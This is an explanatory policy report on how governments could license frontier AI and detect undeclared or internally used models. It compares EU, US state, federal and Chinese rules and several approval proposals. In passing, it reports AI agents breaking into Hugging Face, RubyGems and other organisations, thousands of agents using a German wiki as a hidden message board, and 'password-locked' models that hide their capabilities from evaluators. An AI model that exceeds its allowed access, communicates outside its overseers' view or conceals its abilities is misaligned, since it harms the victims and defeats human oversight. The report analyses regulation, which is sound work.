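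China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply regardless of training compute. A company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials test a service before they accept the filing, so the filing works much like a licence. The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024. It publishes the list, so anyone can check whether an AI app in a Chinese app store is on it. But the measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Moonshot or DeepSeek could therefore use a new model for its own research without filing.

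### Proving that the law applies

Officials who enforce these laws may be unable to demand the facts that would prove a law covers a company until they have proved that it does, a problem Kwon and Casper described in January 2026.

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only to automate its own research. The federal bill would arguably require the company to take part in the testing programme, if such research counts as use in interstate or foreign commerce. But the Department of Energy would have no reason to contact the company, because it has released nothing. If the department asked for the weights, the company could claim that its model was below the threshold, and officials would have no evidence to the contrary. Kwon and Casper think a company could go undetected for years unless an employee reported it or it released the model.

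In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the US Supreme Court let a labour official demand a newspaper company's records before anyone had established that the wage law covered the company. A legislature could explicitly give an AI regulator the same power by letting it ask any large buyer of computing power whether it had trained a covered model. Officials would still need some reason to question one company rather than thousands of others, and that reason has to come from a source other than the company's own filings, such as data on chip sales, a cloud provider's records or a tip from an employee.

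New York requires large developers of frontier models to register. A developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. By registering, a company in effect accepts that the law covers it, which makes it harder for the company to dispute the office's later requests. Failing to register when required breaks the law even if the company's models have harmed nobody, so officials can act as soon as they find an unregistered developer.

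The register will help least with finding little-known developers. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue are rarely obscure, but a well-funded start-up with few sales could train a frontier model without being large enough to register. The law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Because the register lists companies rather than models, a registered developer could train several models between renewals without the office learning of any of them from its statement. The office would learn much more if each statement included an inventory of models above the threshold and the developer updated it every quarter, when its risk summary is already due.

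### Whether internal use counts

Whether the AI Act covers internal use depends on several provisions read together. A company puts an AI system "into service" when it supplies the system for its own use. Internal use usually involves connecting a model to tools and servers, which makes the model part of such a system. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding by themselves, treats a model used this way as if it were on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would reach most models that companies rely on internally. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for outsiders, except for models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant duties.

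However, the Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper doubt that a company could use the scientific exemption for a model that speeds up work on its next commercial product. The limits of both exemptions are untested, and a developer with good lawyers could dispute them for a long time.

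SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a large developer's framework to address the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. Both also require the developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results. A developer could let 50 researchers use a model for six months and still claim that the use was not extensive.

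The federal bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deployment does not affect a developer that keeps its system internal.

### Missing documents and missing models

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent AI companies its first requests for information within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, while the legal news site Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on the requests on 26 August.

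Some of the requests, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom the Commission did not name. Officials asked them about protection against theft and misuse, outside evaluations and monitoring after launch. Other requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in the office's informal compliance talks. Officials asked these companies for the missing summaries and an explanation of how they follow EU copyright rules.

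Officials could find the 30 companies by comparing a public list of general-purpose models on the EU market with a public list of the summaries that the Act requires for each one. The comparison requires no inspection powers and very little technical skill. AIAL, the Irish research group, did it with public information and found 20 summaries missing. Officials could not use this method to find a model that a company uses only internally, because it appears on neither list.

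A missing summary is not always a violation. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. An official can usually check whether this extra time applies by looking up the model's launch date. Checking whether a published summary is accurate is much harder, since the official would need to examine the training data.

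The requests to the most advanced developers could in principle reveal hidden models too. The AI Office already knows about OpenAI and Google, and could ask each for a list of all its models above the threshold, released or not. Mondaq's account of the August requests does not mention such a list. A false answer would at least leave a written statement that investigators could later compare with the company's records. It would also expose the company to a fine for misleading the Commission, whether or not the Act covered every model on the list.

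### OpenAI's report on an unreleased model

The European Commission heard about the Hugging Face break-in before the public did. CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* reported on 31 July that OpenAI had informed the Commission privately. Anthropic had also privately told the Commission about tests in which its Claude models hacked into three organisations. OpenAI filed an incident report with the AI Office as well, though lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether the AI Act required it to.

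The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this duty probably did not apply to the break-in, because it falls on developers that have put a model on the market, and the Act exempts testing before that point. The more capable of the two models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

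The harm may also have been too limited to count as a serious incident. Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Act's definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The break-in arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidelines add cybersecurity breaches but are not binding.

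Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report this incident, but warns that the Act may not cover future ones. OpenAI had also signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out one way to meet the Act's duties. Kwon and Casper read the code as requiring reports of serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if the developer never releases it. They note that the code applies only to models the Act already covers, so it can't settle the dispute about the testing exemption.

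A Commission official took a position between these views. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official as saying that the office will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Act's text gives this reading some support. The legal news service MLex (2026) points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as such a test. Even if courts accept the official's view, the duty would begin only after a developer failed to contain its model, so the regulator would have no right to hear about a dangerous test that stayed within the company.

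OpenAI has not reported every incident. Independent researchers revealed in September that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit.

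Sources conflict over whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which thousands of its agents used a German wiki as a message board between May and July. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026) cites a count of 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. When asked about the wiki, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv says that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. The accounts may differ because the spokesman meant the report on Hugging Face. The code of practice gives little guidance on such a case. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category.

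The code does make it easier to report a doubtful case. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points to a passage in which signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". He also notes that the code requires developers to consider near misses in their own risk assessments, although the Act never mentions near misses. A regulator that later obtained those assessments could learn about incidents that nobody had formally reported.

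Reporting duties are weaker in the US. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires a company to report an AI agent's break-out. They cite Google, which took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox.

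California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois shorten the usual limit to 72 hours. These deadlines apply only to incidents that meet a narrow definition, which is essentially the same in all three states. Fischer and Presta judge that no break-out so far has clearly met it. Most of the incidents California's law describes involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

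### From requests to penalties

If a developer's answers to the AI Office's questions are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer facing such an order can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking the case further (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

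Officials in California and New York have no comparable means of checking the risk summaries they receive. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might notice that a company's records mention a model missing from its reports, though only if the audit covers those records. China's measures let officials inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms, but only for services offered to the public.

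The maximum EU fine is €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because of the fixed amount, even a start-up with few sales could face a serious fine, although it may not be able to pay. Under Article 101 of the Act, the 3% limit also applies to ignoring an information request, as Mondaq reports, although Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for that offence. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation, which is far too little to deter a large company.

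The AI Office has few people for this work. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies. If they supervised only the dozen developers behind the largest known models, there would be about three staff per developer and none left to look for unknown developers. Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These experts can help test a model once officials have access to it, but they are less useful for finding a company that has not come forward.

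The Commission calls informal talks with developers its first tool of choice, but it has gone further with OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office asked both companies in October for information about their agents' attacks. Fischer and Presta write that the office had found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that nothing had changed by 6 December.

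Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the Commission could avoid the argument about exempt testing by treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research, rather than as incidents that the companies failed to report properly. If this succeeded, it would bring some internal work under the Act without a new law. A quick result is unlikely. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of the main duties taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

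In these cases, the Commission already knew both companies, and the companies themselves had told it about the break-ins. The requests and possible proceedings are therefore good evidence that the EU will pursue a developer it can identify, but no evidence that it could find an undeclared model.

### Stopping a visible release in the United States

The US has no licensing law for AI, but in June 2026 its government took two of the world's most capable models offline. That month, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a framework for developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that participation is voluntary because a president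 cannot create a licensing regime or new penalties by executive order unless Congress has already granted the power to do so.

The Commerce Department used the government's export powers to issue the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The shutdown lasted nineteen days according to De Mooy, or two weeks according to TechCentral. Customers lost a supplier without warning, and the government had published no criteria for shutting a model down or allowing it back.

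De Mooy suspects that developers cooperated with the voluntary review because they expected to be worse off if they resisted. OpenAI, for instance, limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before a wider release. The government had just shut down one company's best models, so it didn't need to threaten the others openly. In practice, the arrangement gave officials something like a veto, but without the fixed tests and published standards that an approval regime would have.

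The framework was due in early August, and the White House said it would keep it secret. De Mooy complains that developers can't predict which abilities will trigger a review, when the 30 days begin or what happens when they run out. About 100 organisations had access to restricted models, and nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen the organisations. The administration had also reportedly told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments.

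De Mooy accepts that the government must keep some of its tests secret, but wants it to publish the categories of ability that lead to a review, give written reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. She also proposes that a developer may release its model if the review period ends without a decision. The FDA has a similar rule for starting drug trials, but not for selling drugs. If the regulator had too few staff, De Mooy's rule could let dangerous models reach the public before anyone had finished testing them.

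Later federal steps have not filled the gap. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed in September, consists of pledges. Among the bills De Mooy describes, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require audits and security testing of frontier systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to inform congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident.

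The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked because the government already knew about both models. Anthropic had announced them, and outsiders had tested one. There is no sign that officials had heard of OpenAI's prototype before July, so they would have had no reason to issue such an order about it. The voluntary review wouldn't have alerted them either, because it begins when a developer plans a release, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype. The US government can therefore stop a known model overnight, but it has no general way to learn what else the same company is running.

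A harsh and unpredictable power over releases could make hidden models more common, because the risk of a sudden shutdown after launch gives a developer one more reason to keep its best model for internal use. There is little sign of this so far, as OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra only about three months after the directive.

The table compares the six regimes by how they find developers, whether they cover internal use, how officials can check claims, and what has happened so far.

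| Regime | Who must come forward, and when | Internal use | Checks | Sanctions and use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, within two weeks | Partly covered; the testing exemption is in dispute | Information requests, evaluations, access to source code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or withdrawal from the market; requests since August 2026 |
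| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP publish reports at release; no register | Large developers send quarterly summaries; "extensive" use undefined | No independent check | Up to $1 million per violation; no break-out has clearly met the incident definition |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers register before developing or operating a frontier model | Same as California | No independent check | Up to $1 million for a first violation; takes effect in January 2027 |
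| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers report incidents within 72 hours | Incident definition much like California's | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, when officials ask | Duty to take part, but the release ban does not apply | Code, training data and weights on request | Ban on release; not yet law |
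| China's filing system | Providers of public services, before launch | Exempt | Official tests and inspections | Suspension of the service; 302 filings by the end of 2024 |

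## Whether approval should wait until enforcement is possible

People who agree that regulators would struggle to find models that developers don't declare still disagree about what governments should do. Some would start with lighter rules and add approval later, some would require approval now, and some think governments should not license AI models at all. None of them has a complete solution for undeclared models.

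### Learning from lighter rules

Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for approval may not exist yet, and that governments can learn how to create them by first trying registration, reporting and testing rules. These rules raise many of the same problems as approval, since officials must define which models a rule covers, obtain informative tests, oversee development and deal with firms that don't comply. Early mistakes should also do less harm, because the unnecessary paperwork created by a badly drafted reporting rule is less serious than a veto that can keep a useful product off the market.

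US drug law developed in roughly this order. A 1906 law let officials act only against drugs already on sale, and a 1962 law required proof of effectiveness. In between, researchers made advances in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials, and the FDA built its standards on them. Officials could hardly have demanded modern trials in 1906, because researchers had not yet worked out how to run them. One early exception was a 1902 law that set up something like approval for vaccines.

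The same history shows how much harm this way of learning can do. The elixir that killed more than 100 people in 1937 was a liquid form of a common medicine for strep throat. Its maker, S.E. Massengill, had checked only its flavour, appearance and smell before selling it. According to *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths a month later. An American Medical Association laboratory then found that it contained a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining 234 gallons. Even the law Congress passed the next year gave the agency only 60 days to reject a drug.

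The FDA could collect bottles of a drug, but TechCentral points out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Carpenter and Ezell raise a broader version of this objection to their own approach, warning that the most severe harms could leave society in "conditions from which it is hard to escape". They accept that such risks may call for stricter rules from the start, but they don't say how a government should decide when learning gradually is too dangerous.

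Drug regulation also had most of a century to develop, whereas open-weight models now match closed ones within months.

Lighter rules are easier to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills with rules abroad up to June 2026. It finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that follow the industry's existing practice became law. But if a rule only requires what companies already do, officials learn little from it about what companies would rather not disclose.

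A register lists only the developers who registered, so a state could run one for ten years without learning how many others had left their models undeclared. To find out, officials would have to inspect some companies that had reported nothing. Suppose they inspected a random 50 of a country's 500 largest users of AI chips, and the inspections never missed an undeclared model. If they found none, they still could not rule out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, that about two dozen of the 500 had one. Lighter rules therefore prepare a regulator for approval much better if they come with inspections, which few current laws provide.

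### Approval before training

Salvador's *Certified Safe* describes an approval regime step by step. He adapts the procedure the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft. A new federal agency would review every model a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 FLOP.

The developer would first consult the agency informally and report how much computing power it planned to use. If the plan exceeded the threshold, the developer would apply for a training authorisation. The application would describe the model and its training data, the schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It would also forecast the model's capabilities at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts would check the application, and the developer could not begin training until the agency agreed.

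During training, the developer would test saved versions of the model and compare the results with its forecasts. If the model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and was still improving quickly, the board could pause the run. The developer would have reason to forecast accurately, because forecasting too high would require expensive extra security and forecasting too low could lead to a pause.

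Meanwhile, the agency and the developer would agree on what the developer had to prove about the model. Aircraft rules are specific. For instance, a two-engine plane that has reached 400 feet after takeoff must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2%. AI has few standards like this, and Salvador thinks that writing a complete list of requirements is one of the hardest problems in his scheme.

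After training, the developer would run the agreed tests. The agency would have full access to the model and could repeat a sample of the tests without saying in advance which ones. If satisfied, it would issue a document stating where and how the developer could deploy the model, and any other deployment would be illegal. These rules would also cover internal deployment, though a model for trusted employees might face different requirements from one for the public. After release, the agency would continue to test the model, collect incident reports and inspect the developer, and it could fine the developer or withdraw its permission.

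Salvador rates the obstacles to his scheme as "shallow", "deep" or, where the evidence is unclear, "blurry". He calls undeclared training a shallow obstacle because, he argues, only a few data centres have enough computing power for large runs, and those data centres already had to report their location and capacity to the government.

That rating was optimistic even in 2024. The reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110 and applied to computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. An H100 chip can reach about 10^15, so the duty covered clusters of roughly 100,000 H100s or more. As calculated earlier, 32,000 of them could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. A developer could therefore have trained a model well above Salvador's threshold without reaching the reporting limit. The order is no longer in force, and a run of this size would now be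 much easier to hide in one of the largest known sites. Salvador also proposes identity checks on cloud customers, audits of data centres and tracking features in chips, but a government would have to introduce these first.

He calls secret deployment a deep problem. A company could copy a model as soon as the supervised training run ended and let its engineers use it without permission. It could also show the agency one model and deploy another. Researchers have shown that a developer can "password-lock" a model, so that it seems less capable until someone enters the password.

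Companies in other industries have deceived their regulators in similar ways. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. When regulators noticed discrepancies, the company gave them false explanations until an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told the truth in August 2015. Boeing hid what it knew about unsafe systems while the FAA certified the 737 MAX under the procedure that Salvador takes as his model. In 2021, it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over the fraud.

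Salvador therefore wants to protect and reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021.

Approval before training makes secret internal use somewhat easier to catch, because the agency would already know that the model existed, where the developer had trained it and roughly what it could do. Inspectors could ask for that model's logs. But this helps only with developers who applied for approval. If a developer never applied, the agency would have to discover the training run on its own.

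Salvador supports approval but doesn't claim that a government could run his whole scheme immediately. He says work on tests, deployment requirements and the tracking of computing power must begin early, and suggests that a first version might cover only release. In practice, this is fairly close to Carpenter and Ezell's position.

### Approval at release

Dario Amodei once favoured lighter rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could tell what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have regulated the wrong things. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements could lead the company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on those that mattered very little. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Amodei thinks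 Mythos Preview's hacking abilities have now made the danger plain, and he wants a regulator like the FAA that can block or reverse a release.

This is the gradual approach, with a judgement that its first stage is over. But governments learned mostly about the dangers of the models that companies disclosed. They learned much less about how to find undisclosed models, and Amodei proposes no method for finding them.

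Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, sets out how the law might work. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Independent evaluators would examine their models for four dangers:

- biological weapons
- cyberattacks
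- loss of control
- automated research that could make the other three worse

Anthropic offers lawmakers several options for the power to block a model. In one, an agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, or if the evaluation was inadequate or found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further covered models until it corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. A ban on further deployments could cost a large company far more than most fines. This option is still weaker than drug approval, because a developer would not always need the agency's consent before release.

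A company also wouldn't need permission to use a model internally. Anthropic would have developers publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models they offer to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" ones they use internally. Developers would decide for themselves which internal models met that standard, and a model that staff began using just after one report might go unreported for nearly six months.

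A company that hid such a model would face penalties for misleading statements, and employees and contractors could report it. Outside evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models and could ask questions, but they would rely on the developer to tell them which models those were. A less prominent start-up below both financial thresholds would have no duties under the framework, however capable its model was.

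In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis proposes a less formal arrangement, a new body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that polices US stockbrokers under government oversight. The new body's tests would be voluntary at first and later a condition of entering the US market. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew, a power Axios emphasised in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day or so.

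Hassabis would decide which models count as frontier models by their benchmark scores, whereas the others use training compute. One advantage is that the rules would cover a small team that reached the frontier with a very efficient method, or by modifying someone else's open-weight model, since he exempts start-ups only while their models are below the frontier. But a model has to be trained and tested before it has a benchmark score, so the body couldn't use scores to stop a training run. It also couldn't score a model it didn't know about.

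The voluntary stage has another weakness. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, as saying that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." In his view, international banking and anti-money-laundering bodies succeeded because countries that ignored them faced real consequences.

OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, includes an evaluator that can't block a release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), most of what that plan needs does not exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it.

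The table shows where each proposal would require consent and what might reveal a model that the developer had not declared.

| Proposal | Before training | Before internal use | Before release | What might reveal an undeclared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter rules first (Carpenter and Ezell) | No | No | No | Inspections, if the rules include them |
| Salvador | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Data-centre audits, cloud records, whistleblowers |
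| Amodei and Anthropic | No | No, but reports cover riskier models | Government can block or reverse release | Whistleblowers, outside evaluators |
| Hassabis, first stage | No | No | Voluntary review | Nothing specific |
| Hassabis, later stage | No | No | Yes, for the US market | An attempt to sell the model |

How well a regulator needs to detect AI development depends heavily on which activities require approval. A company that wants to sell a model to millions of people has to reveal it, so a regulator could enforce a rule on commercial releases with few special methods. A rule on training or internal use needs much better detection, because a company can train a model or use it internally without telling anyone.

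### The case against licensing

Libertarian groups and writers opposed AI licences as soon as politicians and executives began to discuss them. They argued, in Carpenter and Ezell's summary, that companies' own rules, intellectual property law, duties of care and lawsuits can deal with the harms.

One objection is that the standards would be arbitrary. Nobody knows how safe a general-purpose model must be or how to measure its safety, so officials would have to draw a line without much evidence. Amodei acknowledges an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. In response, he and Anthropic would limit the veto to four dangers and require the agency to hold models of similar ability to the same standard.

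This makes the rules more predictable, but it brings back the problem of breadth, because a general-purpose model could cause a harm that is not on the list. Salvador warns that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety, and suggests starting with broader principles while models are poorly understood. But broader principles give officials more of the discretion that critics fear. No supporter has found a way to avoid this trade-off entirely.

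Critics also worry about giving anyone so much power over an important technology. After the government took Fable 5 offline, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that officials could use the same legal tool "against any lab, model or company that becomes inconvenient". Supporters can answer that officials already have this power, and that published tests would make its use more predictable. Anthropic also proposes letting developers challenge decisions quickly in court. But TechCentral notes that the Hassabis plan would leave the government's export powers in place, so officials could still act outside the new procedure. Countries that use frontier models without building any would have no say in either case.

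Other critics doubt that licensing would work in practice. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha and colleagues, 2023) examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and Carpenter and Ezell cite it for the point that registration and reporting have feasibility problems too. Those who want to start with lighter rules would therefore face some of the same difficulties in a milder form.

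Salvador cites the same essay on the burden on small firms. He thinks a high compute threshold would spare most of them and that reviews would get faster with practice. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the agency approved more drugs. Eleven months would still be a very long wait for an AI developer.

Salvador doubts that lawsuits could replace approval. A victim would struggle to prove negligence when nobody fully understands the model, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. A court might also excuse a developer that had taken the usual precautions, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers little reason to invent better precautions. Governments can also require approval and allow lawsuits, as they do for drugs.

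Lawsuits would not reveal an undeclared model until it had hurt someone, and perhaps not even then, since a victim like Hugging Face may not know whose model it was. A poorly enforced licensing regime also burdens mainly the developers who obey it, which gives opponents of licensing an argument against it. The best reply is that the most capable models come from a few companies that officials can already name, and those companies can't easily hide a product, though they might well hide a research prototype.

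### Disagreements about facts and values

This dispute is partly about facts. Salvador thinks officials can detect undeclared training fairly easily, whereas Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement one of the greatest obstacles to approval regulation. The evidence on data centres supports Salvador for runs of 10^27 FLOP or more, and Carpenter and Ezell for smaller runs hidden in large, well-known sites. Detection would become easier if governments required chip sellers and cloud providers to report their largest customers.

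People also disagree about how soon severe harm could come. Amodei expects AI that amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if progress continues at its current pace for only a year or two. If he is right, a government that spends ten years learning from lighter rules will be far too late. If progress slows, the government could use those years to avoid a bad law.

Whether approval should wait for better enforcement depends on how likely a catastrophe is. As a rough calculation, suppose approval costs society $10 billion a year in delays and paperwork, and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. In an earlier example, approval removed 72% of the risk when few dangerous models escaped it, but only 40% when many did. Well-enforced approval would then be worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe were above about 0.28% a year, and poorly enforced approval if it were above 0.5%. Someone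 who puts the chance at 2% should want approval now, even with its gaps, and someone who puts it at 0.05% should reject even the well-enforced version. Only someone whose estimate falls between the two thresholds has a reason to wait for better enforcement.

The example leaves out the cost of enforcement and any harm that an imperfectly enforced approval regime might do. If requiring approval drove developers to hide dangerous models, the case for waiting would be stronger.

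Better evidence could narrow these disagreements, but it can't settle how to weigh approving a dangerous model against delaying a safe one. Amodei wants stricter control of AI models, but for the drugs that AI may help to discover, he worries more about delay, since a drug typically spends seven or eight years in trials and review. Carpenter and Ezell caution that a regulator should not choose the harshest rule simply because someone can imagine the end of the world, and that it should also consider how people would respond to the danger.

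People also differ over whom they trust with a veto. Anthropic suggests lawmakers could require the agency to go to court before blocking a model, with temporary orders for emergencies. That would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but it could slow them down when they were right about the danger.
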